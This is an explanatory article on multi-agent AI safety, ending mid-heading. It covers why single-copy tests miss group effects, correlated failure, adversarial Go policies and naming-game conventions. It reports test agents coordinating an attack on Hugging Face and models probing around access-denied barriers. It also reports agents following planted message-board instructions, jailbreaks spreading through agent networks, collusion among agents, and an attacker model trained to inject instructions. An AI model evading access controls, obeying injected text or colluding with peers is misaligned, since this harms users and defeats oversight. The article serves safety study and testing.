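# Interactions among many AI copies that tests of a single copy cannot reach

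## What a test of one copy measures, and what many copies add

Multi-agent safety is the part of AI safety concerned with how AI systems behave around one another. It became a practical subject once companies began running many sessions of the same model, each with tools to write code, send messages and change files. Developers still run most safety tests on one session at a time. Such a test can accurately measure how that session behaves but miss behavior that arises between sessions, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, when a group of its test agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

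### Copies, agents and collectives

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A company loads that file onto many machines to serve its users. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loads the same file and runs the same software, and that the file never changes once loaded (statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2024). A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and context, meaning the text it has received and produced so far. Two copies with the same weights act differently because their contexts differ, or because the software picks each word partly at random. They do not normally share memories. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's guidelines for its models, says that many instances exist only long enough to finish a subtask and have no information about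 the larger job.

An agent is a copy that acts through tools over many steps instead of only answering. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome returns to the model as new text. The report defines a multi-agent system as agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may do this through direct messages, or just through a file that both can edit. A population is all the copies, of one model or several, that can affect one another directly or through something they share.

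Before it was common to run many copies of a model together, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that advanced AI would reach the world as collectives. He reasoned that once a developer has trained a capable model, it has a strong economic incentive to copy the model many times and get more work out of it. Where that work produces new knowledge, copies that exchange findings should get further than copies that do not. Developers have plainly made the copies, though exchange between them is less consistent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists several products that run multiple copies on one problem, including Grok 4 Heavy, whose agents work in parallel, and Claude Code, which hands subtasks to further copies. But Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that, outside coding tools, firms rarely connect agents on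 purpose.

### How a single-copy test works

A single-copy test runs one copy at a time in an environment with no other live AI agents. The tester chooses a sample of situations, defines what counts as misbehaviour in them, runs the model in each and reports the share of runs that failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes a typical test. Each run puts the model in a simulated workplace just after it hits a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and the model fails if it looks for a way round. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

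Rates that high are easy to measure. Suppose instead that a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs. The chance that 1,000 independent test runs all pass is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 0.905, so the test would find no failures roughly nine times in ten. Yet a million comparable runs after release would produce an expected 100 failures. Passing all 1,000 test runs rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, and a rate just under that limit would produce nearly 3,000 failures in a million runs. OpenAI gives a similar caution about the tests in which Astra never failed.

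Testers can bridge part of this gap without running a population. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query the model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer. They call that chance the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p1 to pn, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

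1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, so the method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, plots them on a scale where the extreme tail should fall along a straight line, and extends the line to a deployment of any size. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

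That is a good result for a problem of scale alone. It depends on the paper's stated assumption that the test queries and the deployed queries come from the same distribution. This assumption is hard to satisfy in a population of copies, because other copies write part of what each copy reads.

### What the test holds fixed

In a single-copy test, the text that reaches the model comes from a script, a simulated user or a prepared set of files. In a population, some of it comes from live peers, which respond to what the copy has just done. The copy may then conform, adopting what its peers say or do over its own evidence, or it may start an error cascade by accepting a peer's mistake and building on it. Deliberate attacks can also spread between peers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to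 a million agents. A single doctored image triggered instructions that override a model's safety training, and these spread through the agents' routine exchanges until they had compromised the whole network. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. Testing one agent could have revealed that the image works, but not how fast the attack spreads.

Testers also tend to give each run a fresh environment, because runs that interfere with one another are hard to compare, but deployed copies share servers, code repositories and queues. Reid and colleagues note that even agents that work for different employees and were never set up as a team can interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A request that is harmless from one copy may bring down a service when thousands of copies send it at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging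 multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents flooded a shared job queue this way.

Finally, a test of one copy leaves out effects that build up over time. The test starts from a prepared state and resets afterwards, whereas in use a model's outputs end up in the documents, websites and training data that later copies and successor models take in, which creates a feedback loop. Hammond and colleagues give a small example of how errors build up in this way. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they checked how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Spread evenly, that is a loss of about 6% per rewrite, small enough that the model might well pass a test of one rewrite.

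Much of what shapes interaction among copies lies outside the model. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists the variables that govern interaction: who can address whom, which outputs each agent sees and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, and how much they remember. A designer can change any of these without changing the weights, and the group may then behave differently. A single-copy test score does not account for these variables.

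### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Because copies share weights, their failures may not be independent, even if the copies never communicate. This dependence does not change the expected 100 failures in a million runs, but it does change the spread around that figure.

Let N be the number of copies, each making one run, p the probability that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between one copy's failure and another's. An r of 0 means that the failures have no statistical link, and an r of 1 means that all the copies fail together or not at all. Each copy contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the total number of failures. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies contributes a further r·p(1 − p). Added together, these give

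variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With N at one million, p at 1 in 10,000 and r at zero, the variance is about 100, so the standard deviation is about 10. An operator could expect between 80 and 120 failures nearly every time. If r is instead 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice by comparing two copies, the bracket grows from 1 to about 10,000 and the standard deviation rises to about 1,000.

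When a count cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation ten times the mean indicates that failures come in rare, large bursts. Suppose a million copies work each day, and on about one day in a hundred they all encounter a trigger, such as a corrupted web page. On that day each copy has about a 1% chance of failing, and on other days none. The average is still 100 failures a day and the correlation is 0.01, but the operator sees around 99 days with no failures for every day with about 10,000. This is called correlated failure, in which many copies fail together because they share weights, context or a trigger.

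Failures still come in bursts however many copies are added. When failures are independent, the ratio of the spread to the mean shrinks as N grows, which is why insurers like large pools of customers. With any fixed positive r, that ratio levels off, at ten in this example. An ordinary single-copy test draws its situations separately and reports the share that failed, so it estimates p but provides no information about r. If all the tests are run on a day when failures are unusually rare, even the estimate of p will be wrong.

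No one has published a value of r for serious misbehaviour, so 0.01 is only an illustration, but there is reason to think the true value is not negligible. Reid and colleagues observe that one flaw in an agent's design can recur identically in every instance, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance" because they take very similar actions in similar contexts, even when they have a vast range to choose from. When its researchers asked agents to write short fiction without specifying a subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects copies in ordinary use to behave less uniformly than its experimental groups did, because their contexts vary more. Using models from different developers should also reduce this uniformity, though the effect may be limited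 because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, developers' training data overlap heavily.

The formula also treats p as a constant. When copies communicate, one failure can make the next more likely, and both p and r then depend on how the group is organised.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used classification of what can go wrong between agents comes from Hammond and colleagues, a group of 44 researchers brought together by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. They left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sorted the rest by the agents' goals and what their designers want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, for example because each picks a sensible strategy that is incompatible with the others'. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents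 whose goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing agents for rival sellers keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion if there is no explicit agreement.

Seven risk factors make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulties with commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that only the group has) and weaknesses in multi-agent security. The categories overlap, according to the report, and a single incident can involve several of them.

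Two agents may each serve their own user faithfully and still do harm if the users' interests clash, so a perfect score for each agent tested alone would not rule out such harm. The taxonomy lists possible dynamics without estimating how often they occur. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, acknowledged in February 2025 that most of them had not yet emerged.

### One policy, many copies

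There is a serious argument that running many copies changes less than it seems to. A model's weights define a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the model's next output in any context. Copies with the same weights have the same policy. A copy among a million others still responds only to the text in its context, so a tester who gave the same text to a copy running alone would get the same behaviour with the same probabilities. On this view, a population adds new inputs but no new behaviour, and testers should simply write better inputs.

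Tests with only one live agent can measure part of how a model treats its peers. OpenAI gave a single copy a browsing task in an environment with no internet connection but with a simulated message board, which the testers had filled with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. Anthropic had one live agent make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while its Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

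In a test of one copy, it is hard to know which messages to put on the board. OpenAI drew on what it had seen in the Hugging Face attack when it designed its tests of communication between agents, and by then a population had already produced its own message board. Nobody can look up the right messages in advance, because the policy produces each one in response to earlier messages that were produced the same way, and a small difference near the start can change the whole exchange. The dependable way to generate such messages is to run the copies together in a population test, which evaluates a whole group of interacting agents and measures a group outcome.

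In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson accepts that a test of one agent might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but says it cannot show how a wider swarm would evolve or what the swarm could do. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied misaligned ideas spreading from agent to agent and found the risk easy to mitigate for now. Anderson takes this as possible evidence that realistic peer messages are hard to produce artificially, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that such ideas do not yet spread easily.

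Even a tester with the right messages would have to add up the effects of all the copies. A shared server fails under the total of the requests it receives, and the log of any one copy may contain nothing worth flagging. The failure follows from the policy all the copies share, but watching one copy is a poor way to find it, just as watching one driver is a poor way to find a traffic jam.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that multi-agent dynamics "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is roughly accurate as a description of practice, though too strong in principle. Population tests have some of the same weakness, because a deployed population with other tasks, tools and neighbours may produce different messages from the group tested in the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues regard this as the fundamental challenge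 for simulations of agent networks, which have to be faithful enough to predict real behaviour and still simple enough to analyse.

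## Hide-and-seek and Go: strategies that only opponents bring out

Games are convenient for studying behaviour that depends on who else is present, because researchers can change the opponent and keep everything else the same. In 2019, agents that OpenAI had trained to play hide-and-seek used their surroundings in ways their designers had not known were possible. In 2022, researchers trained a Go program that nearly always defeated KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, even though amateurs could beat the new program.

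### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two small teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers, in an arena with walls, rooms, movable boxes and ramps. An agent could walk, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team could not move it. Each episode began with a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move. After that, the hiders scored +1 at each time step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents got no credit for touching a box or a ramp.

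The agents started with random weights and learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. They trained through self-play, meaning their opponents were copies of themselves. Each copy had its own observations and memory, but all of them improved together, so an agent's opponents grew stronger at the same rate it did. Training went through six stages.

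| Episodes of training (approximate) | Team that changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Bring a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall |
| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
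| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

The designers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, since ramps seemed to be the seekers' only way over a wall. Riding a box, which they named box surfing, depended on a detail of the simulator. An agent's movement action applies a force to its own body whether or not it is standing on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves will drag the box along. In *Emergent tool use*, its post on the experiment, OpenAI describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported." In other runs, hiders used the collision physics to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. These are examples of reward hacking,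 or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

### Why the rules did not give the strategies away

The rules allowed all six strategies from the first episode, but not all were worth using then, because the reward for each depends on what the other team currently does. A ramp doesn't help a seeker until there is a wall to climb. Locking the ramps wastes a hider's preparation time unless the seekers have learned to climb, and box surfing is a clumsy way to travel if a seeker can carry an unlocked ramp. To predict these strategies from the reward and the physics, a designer would have had to work out the whole chain of replies in advance.

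OpenAI also trained agents in this environment without the contest, rewarding them for reaching states they had rarely visited. These agents moved objects about with no apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Both groups had the same objects and physics, so competition is the best explanation for the difference.

Even training the teams against each other did not guarantee that every strategy would appear. About 270 million episodes passed between the fourth stage and the fifth, and anyone who stopped the experiment in that time could reasonably have concluded that the agents' behavior had stabilized. Runs with smaller batches, of 8,000 or 16,000, did not get even that far, and their agents never learned to lock the ramps in the training allotted to them. The average reward was also little help in judging progress, because one team's gain is the other's loss, so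 both can improve a great deal without changing it.

### Autocurricula, and how self-play goes in circles

The hide-and-seek paper's title borrows the term "autocurricula" from DeepMind researchers. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) define an autocurriculum as a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another as each adapts. A challenge is a change in how well one policy performs compared with others. In their example, a person alone at a Go board places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the task becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

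Leibo and colleagues also point out that an autocurriculum may stop producing anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and suppose that the opponent plays the three moves with probabilities r, p and s. The expected scores are then

rock: s − p; paper: r − s; scissors: p − r.

Against an opponent that plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, paper averages 0.4 points per game, rock averages zero and scissors loses 0.4. A learner training against that opponent therefore shifts to paper. The next version shifts to scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so training appears to succeed every time, but the scissors player loses to the rock player from two versions earlier. Only a player that chooses each move a third of the time has no weakness to exploit, because every move averages zero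 against it. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

One partial fix is fictitious self-play, which trains each new version against a mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, once the three moves are equally common in the mixture, none has an advantage, and new versions stop switching moves to beat the previous one. This protects against strategies that earlier versions have played, but not against the exploitation of a weakness that no version has tried to exploit.

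Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a position that occurs in a fraction d of its training games, and the mistake lowers its result in those games by c on average. Its average training result then falls by d × c. If both players are copies that almost never choose the moves leading to that position, d might be one in a billion, so training puts almost no pressure on the agent to correct the mistake. An outside opponent that steers towards the position can reach it in almost every game. The mistake then lowers the agent's average result by almost c, even though its weights have not changed.

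### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tried to deal with both problems when it built AlphaStar, a program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Players in that game build armies from many kinds of unit, some of which beat others as rock beats scissors. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. DeepMind therefore trained a league of opponents, some of which were not trained to be good players in general.

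*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the design of the league. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat everyone. They played one another and past members of the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents and looked for flaws in them. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier state so that they would find different attacks. Over 44 days, training produced almost 900 distinct players.

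Exploiters made the main agents better. In a reduced version of the experiment, main agents trained only with one another reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. An ordinary rating can also hide forgetting. Plain self-play scored 1,519, almost the same as the mixed method the league used, but its win rate against the past version that beat it most often averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixed method. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Oriol Vinyals said AlphaStar had learned to plug a planned gap in a defensive wall with a single unit, and he credited this "especially" to the exploiters.

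The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. But it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions did not measure how far people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, one of the professionals who praised it, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The league made AlphaStar harder to exploit, but nobody showed that it could withstand a determined opponent.

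### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go offered a harder test of whether great strength removes such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and can search ahead before each move. "Visits" to possible future positions measure the amount of search. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

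The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns in each game, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights and played by the normal rules. An adversary that started with random moves would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers trained it first against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

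The first adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack depended heavily on one rule, and the researchers stopped it with a simple fix. They barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

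They trained a second adversary against this patched version, and it exploited a much more serious flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only slowly. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

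This adversary was trained with about 14% of the compute used for KataGo and still lost to human amateurs. The amateurs lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the adversary, and the adversary loses to the amateurs, so a rock-paper-scissors cycle persisted at a superhuman level of play. Some theorists had argued that such cycles fade in games like Go as players improve. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had never trained against.

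### Why self-play missed the ring, and how the defences fared

Self-play had corrected weaknesses that a copy of KataGo would find and exploit. To set up the ring, the adversary plays moves that are poor by normal standards and that a copy of KataGo would seldom choose, so the resulting positions would have been very rare in training. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new network given 32 visits per move won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. This small amount of practice was so effective that lack of experience must have been a large part of the problem.

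It was probably not all of it. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games using a slightly different version of the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's training on hand-made positions, which Wu had continued and extended. The second alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type could not process a large ring as a whole. In the table below, each adversary had trained against the defended program or a close predecessor.

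| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more hand-made positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
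| Vision transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

Defending against a fixed attack was easy. After nine rounds, the defender beat the earlier attackers in nearly every game with a modest amount of search. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, then beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. The defence still had some value, since the same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring that humans find equally easy to answer, which suggests that the program had learned particular shapes but not the general idea.

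The vision transformer's defeat showed that the older type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause, because a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, but they could not rule out a problem with deep learning in general. Both groups of Go researchers suggest training against a varied population, as AlphaStar did. This would take more computing power, and neither group tried it on KataGo.

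Self-play agents have weaknesses of this sort in other games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines an adversary that removes selected moves from a self-play agent's options in small poker games and other environments. Removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. An opponent in an ordinary game cannot remove moves, so this is a different kind of attack, but it also exposed weaknesses that normal play had not corrected.

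### Self-play with language models

Self-play is much older than these programs. IBM's TD-Gammon learned backgammon that way in 1992. Researchers have since applied self-play to language models, partly because people can write only so many training problems. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model act as both the challenger that writes a task and the solver that attempts it. Other projects have a language model play games against itself, as TD-Gammon did.

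In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker and a simple negotiation game. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, without practice on any of their questions. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also did worse, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Liu and colleagues found that three ways of reasoning, all already familiar to people, carried over from the games to mathematics: working through cases, calculating expected values and spotting patterns.

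Their training method also had a failure of its own. The same weights play both sides, so every win for the model is also a loss, and some seats are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b of the reward R for each role in each game, and train on

A = R − b.

If the first player's average score is 0.4, a win as first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets less credit for winning from the better position. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty text in place of their reasoning.

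By October 2026, language models were also writing the games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one write 26 new games, which they expanded into hundreds of checked variants. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's self-play on these games raised its score from 45.5% to 62.5% on a different set of 13 tests, and its own self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating the larger model. The variety of games had a smaller effect, since the same amount of training text from the three SPIRAL games brought the model to 60.6%, compared with 62.5%, before its own self-play. The benefit of variety did grow as Li and colleagues added more families of games.

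The closest parallel to hide-and-seek comes from security training at OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to plant misleading instructions in material that other models read, such as emails and web pages. The attacker was rewarded when the manipulation worked, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting it and finishing their original task. As in hide-and-seek, strategies came in stages. The attacker found an approach, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. Crude attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks emerged only later. One of these used text that imitated the defender's own reasoning, which Wallace and colleagues describe as a new kind of attack when the attacker found it.

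The choice of opponents mattered here too. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, pushed it to search for each one's weakness. Later attackers also did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so training does not seem to have just cycled through the same strategies.

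OpenAI used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6, and the attacker then succeeded in under 4% of attempts against that model in one set of test scenarios. The Go results are a reason for caution about this figure, because the attacker had trained on models up to GPT-5.5, and KataGo also looked safe against an old adversary until researchers trained that adversary further against the new networks. Training a new attacker against the finished model would be a more demanding test. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness remains far from solved.

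### From game agents to language models

Some of these lessons should hold for any trained system, because they do not depend on the rules of Go. A high average score is weak evidence of how an agent will handle positions that an opponent has to work to create. An agent that resists every known attack may have learned to resist only those attacks. Training against a single partner leaves gaps that a varied group would find, and the OpenAI security work repeats this finding with language models.

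Copies of a language model might need only a few exchanges to arrive at a strategy that game agents would take months to discover, because language models are trained on accounts of bluffing, bargaining and cheating before they meet an opponent. Hide-and-seek agents started with no such training and needed 380 million episodes to reach box surfing. Learning from human data first can make a large difference: AlphaStar began with human games, and a version trained without them reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for a version trained with them. The strategies that language models find may also be easier for people to foresee, because they are more likely to resemble something already written down.

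Skills also seem to transfer more widely in language models than in OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. Those agents could move boxes precisely enough to build a shelter, but they learned other tasks that called for similar skills only slightly better than agents without that experience. The language models that Liu and colleagues trained on poker and tic-tac-toe improved at mathematics. If harmful strategies transfer as readily as useful ones, a harmful strategy learned against one kind of opponent could appear in work unrelated to games.

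An autocurriculum in the strict sense also needs agents that learn from one another, but a deployed model's weights do not change as it works. The model can still adapt within its context. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker with frozen weights a series of tries against a defender and let it see each result. The attacker succeeded more often this way than with the same number of independent attempts. Deployed copies that read one another's replies could adapt in a similar way, though what they learn is lost when the context ends unless someone saves it or trains on it. OpenAI has also trained some of its models to work with other agents, so part of the learning does change the weights.

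Finally, every game here has a winner and a loser, and a program keeps score. Some tests of finished models are also competitive, such as Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses. But most deployed copies are not trying to defeat one another. They share a task or just a server, and neither they nor their operators have a score that shows when the group has started to do something new.

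## The naming game: how group size changes what identical models choose

In the naming game, two players each pick a name and score points if they pick the same one. Neither player gains from the other's failure, so the game is more like copies sharing a task than hide-and-seek or Go is. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to study how a population can settle on a convention, such as a word or a greeting, with nobody in charge. When researchers ran it with language models, they found that identical copies can choose differently depending on the size of their group, and that a group may settle on the opposite of what one copy would choose.

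### How the game works

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, designed the version that later studies build on. Each interaction has five steps:

1. A program draws two agents at random from the population.
2. It gives each agent the rules, the available names in random order, and a record of that agent's own last five interactions, including what its partners chose.
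3. Both agents choose a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and drops the oldest entry once a record holds more than five.

The agents are not told that they belong to a population. Their prompt describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and has them choose Player 1's move, although the agent playing Player 2 keeps changing. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the group.

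Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents with a choice of ten letters, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the groups eventually agreed on a single letter. All except the groups running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by the fifteenth population round, with each agent playing about twice per round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

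### A bias that no single agent has

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent picked A at the start. But groups also favoured particular letters when their members' first choices showed no preference.

To find the source of this bias, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to different histories. The agent picked M 50.8% of the time on its first choice, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It picked M 48.7% of the time on its second choice, again effectively even, and 56.3% of the time on its third. The table shows how often the agent's third choice was the letter its latest partner had used.

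| The agent's first two interactions | If the partner's latest letter was M | If the partner's latest letter was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same figure in both columns. This one followed its partner to M more readily than to Q, especially after two mismatches. Averaging over the eight histories, which are about equally likely, gives the 56.3%. M's advantage then grows, because agents that meet M more often also match on M more often. Asking a single copy for its first choice many times, the obvious test for bias, would have found no bias.

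Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to a convention. They filled every agent's record with one letter, then added committed agents, which always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. The 2% result came from a group of 48, so one agent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

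### Changing only the number of agents

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, kept the game the same and varied the size of the group. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B or QwQ-32B, a model in the Qwen family. The agents chose between two words, and the researchers tested eleven pairs with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

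Asking a model for every choice would have made large groups too expensive. But an agent's choice in this game depends only on its record, and there are few possible records. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, since each player says one of two words, so the number of records holding up to five interactions is

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365.

The researchers extracted each model's word probabilities for all 1,365 records, then ran the game from the stored table. This let them study groups of two to a million agents, according to Quadir's announcement of the study for City St George's, University of London. In the preprint's supplement, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared stored probabilities with answers that Phi-4 wrote out in full and found significant differences for 4 of 64 records, about as many as chance would produce.

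Groups of 24 agents departed from their members' first preferences in three ways. GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" in their first choices, and their groups amplified this bias by settling on "Mexican" even more often. Groups whose members had no initial preference between "White" and "African" developed a bias towards "African". Groups whose members initially favoured "straight" over "gay" usually reversed that preference and agreed on "gay".

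The direction of convergence also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his". The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. The other two effects appear to come from how language models respond to their histories, as in the Q and M example.

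Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose steeply with size:

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

For nearly every model and word pair, there was a group size above which the same word always won. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size could also change which word a group favoured. Llama groups switched from "straight" to "gay" only when they had six or more agents, so a test with five would have missed the change. For two word pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", small Llama groups agreed but large ones often stayed mixed.

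### Why large groups become predictable

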